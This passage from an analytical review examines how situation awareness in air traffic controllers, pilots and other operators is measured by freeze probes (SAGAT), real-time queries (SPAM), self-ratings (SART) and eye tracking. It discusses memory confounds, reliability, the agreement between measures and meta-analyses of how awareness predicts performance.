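Endsley also argues that experts don't depend much on working memory, the small store that holds information for immediate use and loses it within seconds unless a person keeps refreshing it. Experts can attach new facts to knowledge they already have, so they remember those facts longer. The best-known evidence comes from a 1973 study in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage largely disappeared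 when the pieces were placed at random.

An experienced controller might remember a conflict in the same way, as a familiar problem with a familiar solution. Experts can therefore probably answer many SAGAT queries without straining their memory. This argument applies less well to call signs, which have little meaning, and to studies that use students. Wickens links the distinction between long-term and working memory to how fast a situation changes. A lasting memory of an aircraft's altitude is useful only until the aircraft climbs, so people who follow fast changes have to keep updating what they know.

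Endsley's most direct evidence comes from the proceedings she edited with Garland, where she reports that researchers can ask questions for five or six minutes after a freeze without memory decay. A two-minute stop should therefore be safe.

By contrast, Gugerty's 1998 work on driving found that people forgot information about a moving scene over the 14 seconds they took to report all of it, according to De Winter and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible if people lose some details in the first few seconds and keep the rest for minutes, since comparing answers after one minute and after five would then show no decay. Experts may also forget less than ordinary drivers.

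Accuracy could also stay steady because pilots are guessing from experience rather than remembering the situation, since their guesses would be about as good after five minutes as after one. Even perfect evidence against forgetting would not resolve the call-sign objection, because controllers can't forget a call sign they never memorised.

Finally, Endsley argues that SAGAT scores are not generally related to working memory capacity, though they would be if the method simply tested memory. One exception is *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots' Situation Awareness* (Çak, 2011), which tested 36 pilots in a demanding simulated flight. Working memory capacity and expertise together explained 58% of the variation in the pilots' scores on questions they answered away from the task. Some of that is due to expertise, so working memory alone may explain much less.

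A correlation between SAGAT scores and working memory is also hard to interpret. People with a good working memory may find it easier to keep track of traffic, in which case their higher scores would reflect better awareness. The lack of a correlation wouldn't show that SAGAT measures awareness rather than memory, either. A controller with an excellent memory may still rely on the screen for call signs, because memorising them would waste effort.

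### Covering the display

A more informative test is to ask similar questions with the display hidden and with it visible. If working memory only helps people recall a hidden display, it should affect their answers only when the display is hidden. If it helps them understand the situation, it should affect their answers in both conditions.

Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, summarise an experiment of this kind that Gonzalez and Wimisberg published in 2007. Participants played a computer simulation over several days and took a test of working memory. The researchers stopped the simulation and asked questions with the display either blanked out or still showing.

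| | Display hidden | Display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Did scores improve with practice? | Yes, for questions about perception and comprehension, but not projection | No |
| Did working memory predict scores? | Yes, more for perception than for projection | No |

The right-hand column supports the critics. Working memory became important only when people couldn't see the display, which suggests that hiding it adds a memory demand that isn't part of the task. The demand was greater for questions about perception, such as a current value on the screen, than for questions about the future. That fits the contrast between a call sign and a conflict, as well as the experiment on simulated air traffic in which hiding the display harmed answers about particular aircraft more than answers about the traffic in general.

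But working memory mattered less to people's scores as they gained practice. Endsley's account predicts this, because people who have learned a task should have more durable ways to store what they see. Alternatively, participants may have learned what the questions tended to be about and paid more attention to it. Either way, the memory objection is most serious for beginners, who have taken part in many of the experiments on these methods.

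The lack of practice and memory effects when the display was visible may show only that the questions were too easy. If participants could read most of the answers off the screen from the first day, they had little room to improve, and a good memory could hardly have helped them.

### Watching six dials

De Winter and colleagues object to freeze probes for several reasons, including that a few freezes can't show how awareness rises and falls between them. They propose tracking people's eyes instead, and comparing where people look with what is happening there. Eye tracking is continuous and doesn't interrupt people or rely on their memory.

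In a test of this idea, 86 university students each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The pointers moved at random, some faster than others, and the students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew the position of every pointer on a paper form. A drawn pointer counted as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the actual pointer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

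The students got 57.7% right on average. They named the last dial correctly about 30% of the time and the next one 17% of the time. Guessing among six dials would be right 16.7% of the time. The students had little confidence in their answers, rating it 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers measured performance as the share of crossings for which a student pressed the space bar within half a second. They also measured how often the student looked at the right dial within that time. Students who looked at the right dial more often performed much better, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between freeze scores and performance was only 0.20.

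De Winter and colleagues take this as evidence that eye movements measure awareness better. But the comparison favours eye movements, because students could rarely see a pointer cross without looking at its dial, and the researchers used the same brief window for looking and for pressing. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that people respond to more events when they are looking at them. De Winter and colleagues want to know whether eye movements can also predict later performance.

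Freeze scores were also too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. Each student's score came from 42 answers (six dials in seven videos). If every student had the same true score of 57.7%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of:

√(0.577 × 0.423 / 42) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

The actual standard deviation was 8.6 points. The variances are the squares of the two figures, and 7.6² is 78% of 8.6², so only about 22% of the variance in freeze scores reflected real differences between students. Even a perfect relation between what students knew and how they performed would therefore have produced a correlation of only about √0.22, or 0.47. Dividing the observed 0.20 by 0.47 gives a rough estimate of 0.43 for the correlation without the noise, which is well below 0.78 but not negligible.

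It is also unclear whether the students had forgotten where the pointers were. They could look at only one dial at a time, and a pointer on one of the six dials crossed its threshold about once a second. A student who had last looked at a fast dial three seconds before the end might remember the pointer's position and still give a wrong answer, because it had since moved. A freeze probe would correctly record that the student didn't know the pointer's current position.

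The random pointers were also rather like the random chess positions, because they gave students no pattern to help them remember. An operator watching real instruments can often work out one reading from another. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task such as running a nuclear power plant.

People can look at something without being aware of it. Students failed to press the space bar for 39% of the crossings they had looked at. Some of these failures may have been slow reactions, but drivers also crash into things they have looked at without noticing.

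### Knowledge that people can't report

People may also know things that they can't put into words. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and may be unable to say afterwards which gear the car was in. De Winter and colleagues argue that much skilled behaviour works this way, with events triggering a response that never reaches conscious attention. SAGAT, SPAM and self-ratings would all miss this knowledge because they depend on what people can report.

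*Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a review for the US Air Force, uses the term "explicit" for measures that rely on conscious memory. Implicit measures are based instead on how an event affects what a person does next. For example, a driver may be unable to say that there is a car in the next lane but still wait for it to pass before moving over. This behaviour shows some knowledge of the car that a freeze probe might not detect.

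Implicit measures make it hard again to separate awareness from performance. A driver who waits before changing lanes may have a reason other than the car in the next lane, and a driver who knows about the car might move over anyway out of impatience, so a single action is weak evidence of what someone knew. Researchers would need to show that drivers wait more often when there is a car in the next lane than when there isn't, with everything else the same.

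Endsley agreed in 1995 that people may process information automatically and so be unaware of it, but she considered this only a small threat to SAGAT. De Winter and colleagues recount her three reasons. People can retrieve some of this information from long-term memory when asked. Multiple-choice questions make retrieval easier, because recognising an answer takes less effort than recalling it. People who expect questions will also probably remember more.

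The argument about multiple choice is reasonable, although a list of options also makes lucky guesses more likely. The argument about expecting questions is a problem for SAGAT because it implies that scores will overestimate people's awareness in ordinary work.

Whether unreportable knowledge should count as awareness depends partly on how awareness is defined. A researcher who uses the word only for conscious knowledge can fairly exclude unreportable knowledge. But such knowledge will still help people do their jobs, so some operators will perform better than their SAGAT scores suggest.

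### Right answers without awareness

SAGAT can also make people look more aware than they are, because an educated guess earns full credit.

Suppose 80% of the flights on a route cruise at 33,000 feet. If a controller has noticed a share n of the altitudes and answers "33,000 feet" for the rest, the expected score is:

score = n + (1 − n) × 0.8

If 80% of flights are at their usual altitudes, and controllers give the usual altitude whenever they haven't noticed the actual one, a controller who has noticed half of the altitudes will score 90% and one who has noticed none will score 80%. The scores are similar, but the second controller will be wrong about every flight at an unusual altitude, and those may be the flights that most need attention.

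Turning the formula round gives an estimate of what the controller noticed:

n = (score − 0.8) / 0.2

A score of 90% then means that controllers noticed 50% of the flights. The estimate is rough, because controllers may be more likely to notice a flight when its height is unusual. Researchers can measure how well people score from experience alone by giving the queries to experienced controllers who haven't seen the traffic. They can also include some flights at unusual heights and score those separately.

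Endsley reasonably argues that such guesses are useful at work, but the usual height of flights on a route is background knowledge, which her own definition of situation awareness excludes.

A freeze can also give operators time to work out something they hadn't realised. Fracker distinguishes momentary awareness, which a person has under the pressure of events, from reflective awareness, which comes with time to think. If a query asks about conflicts during a two-minute freeze, a controller who remembers where two aircraft were may work out for the first time that they are going to conflict. The right answer would then show what the controller could infer, but not what they had realised while handling the traffic. A short time limit for each answer would reduce this problem, but would also penalise people who recall things slowly.

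### Memory or search

SPAM avoids most of the memory problem, because people can look at the display. It doesn't treat every kind of ignorance as SAGAT does:

| What the controller knows about a flight's altitude | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers it | Right | Right and quick |
| Has forgotten it but knows where the label is | Wrong, unless a guess is lucky | Right and nearly as quick |
| Has lost track of the flight | Wrong, unless a guess is lucky | Right but slow, after a search |
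| Never noticed the flight but knows the usual altitude | Often right | Right but slow if they check, quick if they guess |

For anyone who accepts the situated view, SPAM's main attraction is that it can use response latency to distinguish the controllers in the second and third rows. Both get the same mark on SAGAT, though only one has lost track of the flight.

But response time also depends on workload and on how long the display takes to read, so SPAM replaces a memory test with one that partly measures how quickly people search the display.

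Evidence is mixed on whether response times show where people keep information. Miles and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Morgan and colleagues, who reasoned that controllers should keep general and important facts in their heads and look up the rest. Controllers did answer general questions faster than specific ones. But, contrary to the theory, they answered questions about important matters no faster than others.

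Miles and colleagues then looked for groups of questions that the same students tended to answer quickly or slowly. They found one group about matters that might need action, such as the closest pair of aircraft, and another about distances that students probably had to look up. They considered this consistent with the situated view. However, students answered fastest about low-priority matters, which they had the least reason to keep in mind, and the situated view alone would not predict that. Miles and colleagues suggest that these questions were simply easier, which shows how hard it is to tell from response time where a fact was stored.

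Questions during the task may also favour people with a different set of abilities. In Çak's experiment, scores on questions asked during the flight were related to pilots' expertise and their ability to divide their attention and suppress an automatic response. Together, these explained 52% of the variation in scores. The link with divided attention may partly reflect real awareness, because pilots need to divide their attention to fly well. But they also need to do so to answer questions while flying, and the result can't separate the two explanations.

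Researchers can measure what an operator knows more accurately by testing separately whether the person knows where something is. The empty map that Endsley and Rodgers gave their controllers already allows this. A controller who marks an aircraft in the right place but can't give its call sign would probably find the label quickly, while one who leaves the aircraft off the map may have lost track of it altogether. With SPAM, an eye tracker could show whether the controller looks straight at the right label after hearing a question or has to search for it, regardless of how long the label then takes to read.

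## How far the measures agree with one another

Freeze probes may partly test memory, response times to real-time queries depend on workload, and self-ratings depend on confidence. If these influences are small, the three kinds of measure should still rank people in roughly the same order.

Researchers check how far the measures agree by using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation near 1 between SAGAT and SART would mean that people who score high on one nearly always score high on the other. If the correlation were near 0, knowing someone's score on one would be little help in predicting their score on the other. Researchers expect SPAM's response times to correlate negatively with these scores, because a shorter time counts as better awareness.

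Valid measures need not agree perfectly. A controller who looks up call signs on the screen instead of memorizing them will do better on SPAM than on SAGAT, even if both methods work as intended. But if the measures capture the same thing, their correlations should be well away from zero. When they aren't, one of the measures may be invalid, or the measures may capture different things that are both called situation awareness. The study may also be too small, or its scores too noisy, to detect real agreement.

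### Planning a battle on a university campus

Salmon et al. compared a freeze probe, SART and an interview at Brunel University in England. Twenty students each played a military commander who had to work out what an enemy was doing on the university's campus. Reports from simulated agents appeared on a wall-sized map, and the students marked tall buildings, routes, sensitive areas, and events such as a fire or a sniper.

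The researchers stopped the task at random moments, blanked the wall and asked SAGAT-style queries worth up to 24 points in total. Afterwards, the students filled in SART and took part in an interview based on the Critical Decision Method, a set of questions about the key decisions in a task. The researchers turned each interview into a network of linked facts and scored it against an expert's network.

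No two of the three measures correlated significantly. For SAGAT and SART, the researchers calculated 16 correlations, pairing the total SAGAT score and the score for each level with the total SART score and its three parts. These ranged from −0.23 to 0.375, with nine positive and seven negative.

Salmon et al. conclude that each method reflects a different view of what awareness is. In their study, the SAGAT queries were about particular things, such as platoons and routes, while the SART questions were about general features, such as complexity and alertness, and the interview questions were about goals and decisions at important moments. Salmon et al. recommend SAGAT when researchers can list in advance what people need to know, other methods when they can't, and several methods together for complicated teamwork.

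They also say the results cast doubt on SART and the interview, because only SAGAT scores were related to how accurately students marked the map. This comparison favoured SAGAT, since its queries covered many of the same facts that students had to mark, such as building heights and fires. If SART measures something different from SAGAT, the lack of correlation between them is not evidence that SART measures it badly.

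The study was also too small to show that the measures are unrelated. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant. The highest one, 0.375, has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so it is compatible with anything from no agreement to strong agreement. The projection scores were especially crude. Nobody earned more than one point, and the average of 0.40 means that eight students got one and 12 got none, so the scores give little information about how the students rank.

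### How noise hides agreement

Reliability, as researchers usually calculate it, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people (Krajcsi, 2026, *Reliability and statistical power*). If a SAGAT score has a reliability of 0.52, 52% of the variation comes from differences in what people know, and the rest is noise, such as lucky guesses and the particular queries that came up.

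Noise in either measure makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For example, imagine that SAGAT and SART would correlate at 0.50 if both were free of noise, and that their reliabilities are 0.52 and 0.80. The correlation that researchers can expect to see is:

0.50 × √(0.52 × 0.80) = 0.32

Researchers need about 74 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.32. A study with 20 people would miss it more than 70% of the time. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2018) gives the corresponding figures for other reliabilities. The table shows those figures along with the example above. The true correlation is 0.50 in every row.

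| Reliabilities of the two measures | Correlation researchers can expect to see | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.40 | 46 |
| 0.52 and 0.80 | 0.32 | 74 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 84 |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.26 | 113 |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth, because researchers have rarely measured the reliability of awareness scores. Moens and colleagues found no evidence on the reliability of SART or of real-time probes in any of the 14 reviews they combined. For SAGAT, one review examined five studies, but only two reported evidence on reliability, which was favourable but of low quality. Another study, of nursing students, used Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how consistently people do across the questions in a set, and found values from 0.37 to 0.72. A reliability of 0.52 is therefore plausible for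 SAGAT, but the 0.80 for SART is only an assumption.

Salmon et al.'s results allow another rough estimate of reliability. Their students scored an average of 11.35 out of 24, with a standard deviation of 3.77. If all the students had been equally aware and all the queries equally hard, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.4. The ratio of their squares suggests that luck accounts for about 40% of the variance in scores, which puts the reliability at about 0.6.

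Both estimates may be too low, because they treat uneven knowledge, such as knowing altitudes but not speeds, as noise.

A measure with low reliability can still detect the effect of a new display. Krajcsi explains that reliability depends on both how much people differ and how noisy the measure is. If ten equally skilled controllers all score between 58% and 62% with an old display and between 78% and 82% with a new one, the improvement is obvious. But the small differences between the controllers are probably mostly luck, so their scores would hardly correlate with anything. SAGAT and SART scores could therefore both be higher with the new display and still rank the controllers differently.

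### Tests of knowledge against self-ratings

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM in many kinds of work. According to Moens and colleagues, a few of the studies found moderate correlations between SART and the tests of knowledge, but most found no significant correlation. Results were also inconsistent for CARS and MARS, the self-ratings based on Endsley's three levels. The self-rating for low-event work correlated with SAGAT in one train-driving simulation.

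Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. That may be right, but the number of studies without a significant correlation is weak evidence for it. If the true correlation were 0.50 and the reliabilities were those in the example, about seven in ten studies with 20 people would find no significant correlation, so a few moderate correlations among many null results would be expected. The average correlation would be more informative, because ten such studies would estimate it to within about 0.15, enough to distinguish the expected 0.32 from zero.

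Noise less easily explains negative correlations, because it shrinks a real correlation towards zero without reversing it. Salmon et al. describe a 2000 study of air traffic controllers by Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein. Controllers with higher SAGAT scores for perception gave themselves higher SART ratings overall, but those with higher scores for comprehension and projection rated their understanding lower. In the study that compared SART with QUASA, the true/false test, people with higher SART scores got fewer answers right. One small study could produce a negative correlation by chance, but finding them in two studies makes it less likely that self-ratings are simply a noisy measure of knowledge.

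A more recent study seems to find a strong negative correlation, but it is hard to interpret. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 31 people to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots searched on their own while participants used a tablet to mark hazards and push robots in the right direction. Each five-minute task stopped twice for 14 SAGAT questions with the screen hidden, and participants filled in SART at the end. They did three tasks with different kinds of hazard, then repeated them in a different order.

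SAGAT and SART scores had a correlation of −0.51 on the second attempt. The paper treats this as agreement, stating that people who knew more also felt more aware, but a negative correlation normally means the opposite. The confusion may come from the paper's measure of performance, the robots' distance from the target, because a shorter distance is better. SAGAT scores had a correlation of −0.61 with that distance, which does mean that people who knew more did better.

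How the researchers calculated the SART score is also unclear. The paper gives the usual formula, which subtracts demand, but later describes the score as an average of all the responses, which would count high demand as a sign of awareness. Maya and Tom, the two controllers who differed only in how demanding their traffic was, scored 27 and 15 with the formula, but their average ratings would be 3.9 and 5.1, putting Tom higher. If the researchers used the average, the negative correlation might mean only that people who knew less found the task more demanding. The study can't count as evidence for or against agreement until someone settles the sign and the scoring.

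Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second attempt partly because it produced more significant correlations. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that this kind of selection makes relations look stronger than they are.

Researchers can also create agreement by choosing a scoring method that produces it. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) describes an augmented-reality experiment with 30 people. SART scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the researchers' own labels for how aware people were. A second labelling method gave a correlation of 0.15, which wasn't significant, and the researchers took this as a sign that the first method was more suitable. But a difference that small could easily be chance. And if researchers choose labels for their agreement with SART, that agreement isn't independent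 evidence that SART works.

### Freeze probes against questions during the task

SAGAT scores seem to agree better with scores from real-time queries than with SART ratings, although most of this evidence comes from query methods other than SPAM.

Salmon et al. describe a study by Jones and Endsley (2000) in which air-defence teams worked through an easy and a demanding scenario in a simulator. The researchers used real-time probes, SAGAT, SART and a workload questionnaire. Of the three awareness measures, only the real-time probes and SAGAT correlated significantly with each other. SART was related to workload instead. All three still distinguished the easy scenario from the demanding one, so measures can detect the same difference between conditions even when people's scores on them are not significantly correlated. However, SART may have distinguished the scenarios mainly by their workload.

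In the 2000 study of air traffic controllers, SAGAT scores for perception also correlated with answers to real-time probes about perception. The comparison of SPAM itself with self-ratings is clearer than its comparison with SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report that Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) found no significant correlation between SPAM and SART.

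Agreement between two sets of questions is encouraging, but it could arise because workload affects scores on both, or because people who know the job well or are used to being tested do better on both.

Disagreement between SAGAT and SPAM would be hard to interpret too, because only SAGAT penalises controllers for relying on the screen for call signs instead of memorising them. The methods should agree better about future conflicts, which a controller can't look up so easily. Researchers could test this by calculating the correlation separately for each kind of question. If SAGAT and SPAM agreed about conflicts but not about call signs, the disagreement would probably be due to SAGAT's reliance on memory. If they disagreed about both, at least one of them would have a more serious problem.

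### How independent the case for SAGAT is

Moens and colleagues suggested SAGAT as current best practice in *Human Factors* in January 2026. This gives some support to treating SAGAT as the standard, and SART as the measure that failed, when the two disagree.

The recommendation depends on researchers following the published procedure, publishing their queries and using another method when they can't stop the task. Moens and colleagues also think the right measure depends on what researchers mean by awareness. They recommend self-ratings for studying how people judge their own awareness, and observer ratings for studying behaviour others can see.

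Much of the case for SAGAT depends on its inventor, Endsley. Moens and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for its validity comes from her 2020 and 2021 reviews, but they find it reassuring that these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. The whole case is therefore unlikely to rest on one person's experiments. But a reviewer still decides which studies to include, which of them used SAGAT properly and what counts as a success. Bakdash and colleagues criticise Endsley for using statistical significance to select and score results on the link between awareness and performance.

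The other reviews provide only a limited check. About 10% of the studies appeared in more than one review, so different reviewers have rarely judged the same evidence. Four of the 14 reviews reported assessing the quality of the studies they included.

Using SAGAT as the standard is also circular. Moens and colleagues point out that researchers often judge other tools by whether they agree with SAGAT or with Endsley's three levels. A tool based on a different idea of awareness will tend to look invalid, while one that shares SAGAT's weaknesses may look valid. For example, two memory tests could agree even if neither measured awareness.

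Agreement between very different methods is therefore more convincing. Moens and colleagues mention an infantry study of 14 people in which SAGAT scores correlated with ratings by observers, who watched what people did instead of testing what they remembered. With so few people, a correlation has to be at least 0.53 to be significant, so any significant result is likely to exaggerate the real relation.

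### Which explanation fits best

Many of the null results are probably due to small, noisy studies. A study with 20 people cannot show that two measures are unrelated, so researchers claim too much when they treat a non-significant correlation as proof that the measures capture different constructs.

But noise probably doesn't fully explain why SART and SAGAT disagree. In the air-defence study, SART correlated with workload and SAGAT with the real-time probes, so both were reliable enough to correlate with something, yet they didn't correlate significantly with each other. Endsley and her colleagues also found in 1998 that SART was related to confidence. Together with the negative correlations, these results suggest that SART and SAGAT mostly measure different things.

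Whether that makes SART invalid depends on what researchers use it for. It is a poor test of whether a display helps controllers notice conflicts, but how aware people feel can matter too. *Skilled and unaware* (2017), a study of teams, concludes that people always need the relevant knowledge, but that a low opinion of their own awareness can sometimes help by motivating them to adjust what they do.

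For SAGAT and SPAM, there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations. A better study would start by checking the reliability of each measure, for instance by splitting the queries into two halves and seeing whether the same people do well on both. Doubling the number of comparable queries would also help, raising a reliability of 0.52 to about 0.68 and reducing the number of people needed in the earlier example from about 74 to about 55. Krajcsi also suggests recruiting people who differ more from each other, such as trainees as well as experienced controllers. That makes real agreement easier to detect, but it can produce a misleading correlation, because experienced people may do better on both measures for reasons other than awareness. Researchers should therefore check whether the measures also agree within each group.

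## How well the scores detect differences and predict performance

Researchers can also test a measure on its own by checking whether it detects differences in awareness and whether it predicts performance. Endsley examined both questions in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and similar methods.

### Counting the studies that found a difference

To measure sensitivity, Endsley counted how many studies found a difference in awareness where one might expect it, such as between people with more and less training.

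| Method | Studies that found a difference |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, only studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| SPAM | 64% |
| Other real-time probes | 73% |

Excluding studies that misused SAGAT makes sense if the aim is to find out how well the method works when used correctly. But it makes the comparison with SPAM less fair unless the SPAM studies have to meet a similar standard. SAGAT leads SPAM by 30 percentage points with the exclusion and about 21 without it.

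Excluding nine of every 100 studies would be enough to raise SAGAT's figure from 85.5% to 94%, if all the excluded studies had found no difference. Excluding the same share of SPAM's studies, again only ones that found no difference, would raise its figure from 64% to about 70%. Reviewers who already know the results can also be biased when judging whether a study used the measure properly, because they may look harder for mistakes in a study that found no difference.

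The way successes were counted may also favour SAGAT. Bakdash and colleagues point out that a study counted as a success if it found a single significant difference. Researchers who follow Endsley's procedure test each SAGAT query separately, while SPAM researchers often average the response times. If each test is independent and has a 30% chance of detecting a real difference, a study with five tests will find at least one difference 83% of the time, and a study with two will do so 51% of the time.

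SAGAT may still be the more sensitive method, since workload and caution add noise to response times. Researchers would need to use both methods on the same displays, with the same number of tests for each, to measure the difference.

### One significant result was enough

Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) write in *Human factors and ergonomics* that 89% of studies found such objective measures predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46. Only 46 of the published papers in the review had results on performance, so the 89% doesn't refer to all 243 studies.

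Bakdash and colleagues object to how Endsley reached these figures. Endsley gave a paper one point if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was significant in the expected direction, and half a point if the best result was nearly significant. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as one with ten out of ten.

To see how easy it was to score a point, suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 people, which was the median in these papers. One test then has a 41% chance of finding a significant result. The median paper reported three correlations, so the chance of at least one significant result is:

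1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79, or 79%

The chance keeps rising with the number of tests, even if awareness has nothing to do with performance:

| Correlations tested | Chance of a point if the true correlation is 0.29 | Chance of a point if it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 14% |
| 6 | 96% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |

These figures treat the tests as independent, but tests on the same people usually overlap, so the real chances are somewhat lower. Still, the papers averaged about six correlations each, so a moderate relation could easily produce a success rate of 89%.

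Endsley also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. If five studies of 24 people each found correlations of 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.42 and 0.50, the average would be 0.29, but the average of the two significant ones, 0.42 and 0.50, would be 0.46. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, so an average calculated this way could not fall below about 0.27 even if the true correlation were zero.

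Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations they reported in detail. More than half were not significant. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

Even the average correlation of 0.29 may be too high. Fourteen of the papers mentioned another 139 correlations without giving figures for them, usually saying only that they weren't significant. If those averaged 0.10, for example, the overall average would drop to about 0.22. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One had ten participants but analysed the data as though there were more than 50.

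### Endsley's reply

Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Bakdash and colleagues ignored the logical links between particular kinds of awareness and particular kinds of performance. They make this point briefly in an article defending the field of human factors against two critics who had cited Bakdash's work.

It is reasonable to expect awareness to predict performance only where the two are logically linked. Knowing about a storm may help a controller plan routes, but there is little reason for it to prevent mistakes in reading back instructions. If researchers include many unrelated pairs like this, the average correlation will be low, even if awareness matters a great deal where it is relevant.

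But Endsley used significance to decide which results to average, and a relevant pair can miss significance in a small study, while an irrelevant one can reach it by chance. Researchers could test her argument by listing the pairs they expect to be related before seeing any results, then averaging all of them. The average might well be higher than 0.29.

Bakdash and colleagues estimated that the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.11 within papers and 0.21 between papers. Some pairs of measures in the same study therefore seem to be more closely related than others, but differences between studies, such as the task or the people tested, matter more.

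The 2009 study by Strybel and colleagues, which linked slow answers about conflicts to losses of separation, also gives Endsley some support. Seven students and nine retired controllers each worked through six simulations, and the subject of a question mattered more than whether it required recall or understanding. Participants also warned pilots about nearby traffic more often when they answered questions about conflicts faster than usual. But answer speed explained only 10% of the within-person variation in warnings, and its link with losses of separation was weaker. The researchers tested many combinations of questions and outcomes, so some of these links may be due to chance.

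### Later meta-analyses

Bakdash and a partly different group of colleagues also did their own search for studies. Their 2020 preprint covered 492 correlations from 38 papers, and the average was 0.24. The published version, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022), covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average was nearly the same, at 0.26.

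Controllers can be divided into a better and a worse half on awareness, and again on performance. If the two were unrelated, half of the controllers with better awareness would also be in the better half on performance. With a correlation of 0.26 the share would be about 58%, and with 0.46 it would be about 65%, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Awareness scores therefore give some information about who will do well, but a researcher who used them to pick out the best controllers would often be wrong.

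The correlation also varies widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60 for a particular measure and task. Awareness scores may predict performance fairly well in some studies, while in others people with higher scores may do slightly worse.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive relation between awareness and performance. Of the influences examined, the type of task had the strongest relation with awareness, which is another reason not to expect the same correlation everywhere. The result fits a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 better than a very strong relation or none, but it probably isn't independent of the earlier results, because the reviews are likely to share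 many studies.

### When better answers go with worse performance

A study can also find a significant relation opposite to the one expected. *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* (Strybel, Vu and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 13 pilots flew simulated approaches to Dallas Fort Worth airport. They had to adjust their speed to be ten miles behind another aircraft by a certain point. Each pilot flew four approaches with SAGAT and four with SPAM. The researchers assumed that a pilot with good awareness would make fewer and smaller speed changes.

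Response times in SPAM explained 8% of the variation in how much the pilots changed speed, and correct answers in SAGAT explained 7%. The paper concludes that either method may be suitable. However, these percentages are squared correlations, so they don't show the direction of each relationship. Pilots who were slower to answer SPAM questions changed speed more, as expected, but so did pilots who got more SAGAT questions right, who should have changed speed less.

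The performance measure may be at fault. In half the approaches, the aircraft in front kept turning, so a pilot who noticed would have good reason to adjust speed, while one who didn't might keep it steady. A better test would have been how close the pilots came to the required ten miles. The SAGAT result may also be due to chance, since the analysis treated 52 flights by 13 pilots as though each flight had a different pilot.

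### Twelve controllers, two kinds of question

The 1999 study by Durso and colleagues had a similarly puzzling result and offered a possible explanation. The 12 controllers, who averaged almost 19 years' experience, each handled traffic in five 30-minute simulations. Two contained planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, to see whether they noticed. The researchers used SART, SAGAT and SPAM in one each of the other three simulations, and varied which method went with which simulation.

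For both SAGAT and SPAM, the controllers answered six two-option questions, three about the present and three about the future. In the SAGAT simulation, the traffic stopped for one question at a time, and the controller turned away from the radar to answer it on a laptop.

An experienced controller judged performance in two ways. While watching, he marked each of 27 aspects of the participant's work as satisfactory or not. When the simulation ended, he counted the actions still needed to get every flight through the sector. A low count meant the participant had worked efficiently.

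The two judgements showed little agreement, with correlations of −0.05, −0.47, 0.14 and 0.11 in the four simulations that had both. A measure of awareness therefore couldn't predict both well unless it captured more than one kind of knowledge.

Durso and colleagues then looked for the combination of awareness scores and workload ratings that best predicted each judgement:

| Measure of awareness | Expert's rating of the controller | Actions left at the end |
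|---|---|---|
| SART | 35% explained: more attention available, better rating | 27% explained: higher rated understanding, more actions left |
| SAGAT | 14% explained: more correct answers about the future, better rating | 74% explained: more correct answers about the future, fewer actions left; more correct answers about the present, more actions left |
| SPAM | 53% explained: more correct answers about the present, better rating | 13% explained: slower answers about the future, more actions left |
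| Noticing planted errors when working alone | 69% explained: more errors noticed, better rating | No contribution from awareness |

Workload contributes to most of these percentages, but it predicted ratings inconsistently. Controllers who found the work mentally demanding got worse ratings in the SART simulation and better ones in the SPAM simulation.

Controllers who did better on SAGAT questions about the future were more efficient, but those who did better on questions about the present were less efficient. The four who did well on the present and badly on the future had an average of 24 actions left to perform, compared with eight for the two with the opposite pattern.

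Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present have less attention for planning. This could also explain the odd result for SART, if controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding the current traffic.

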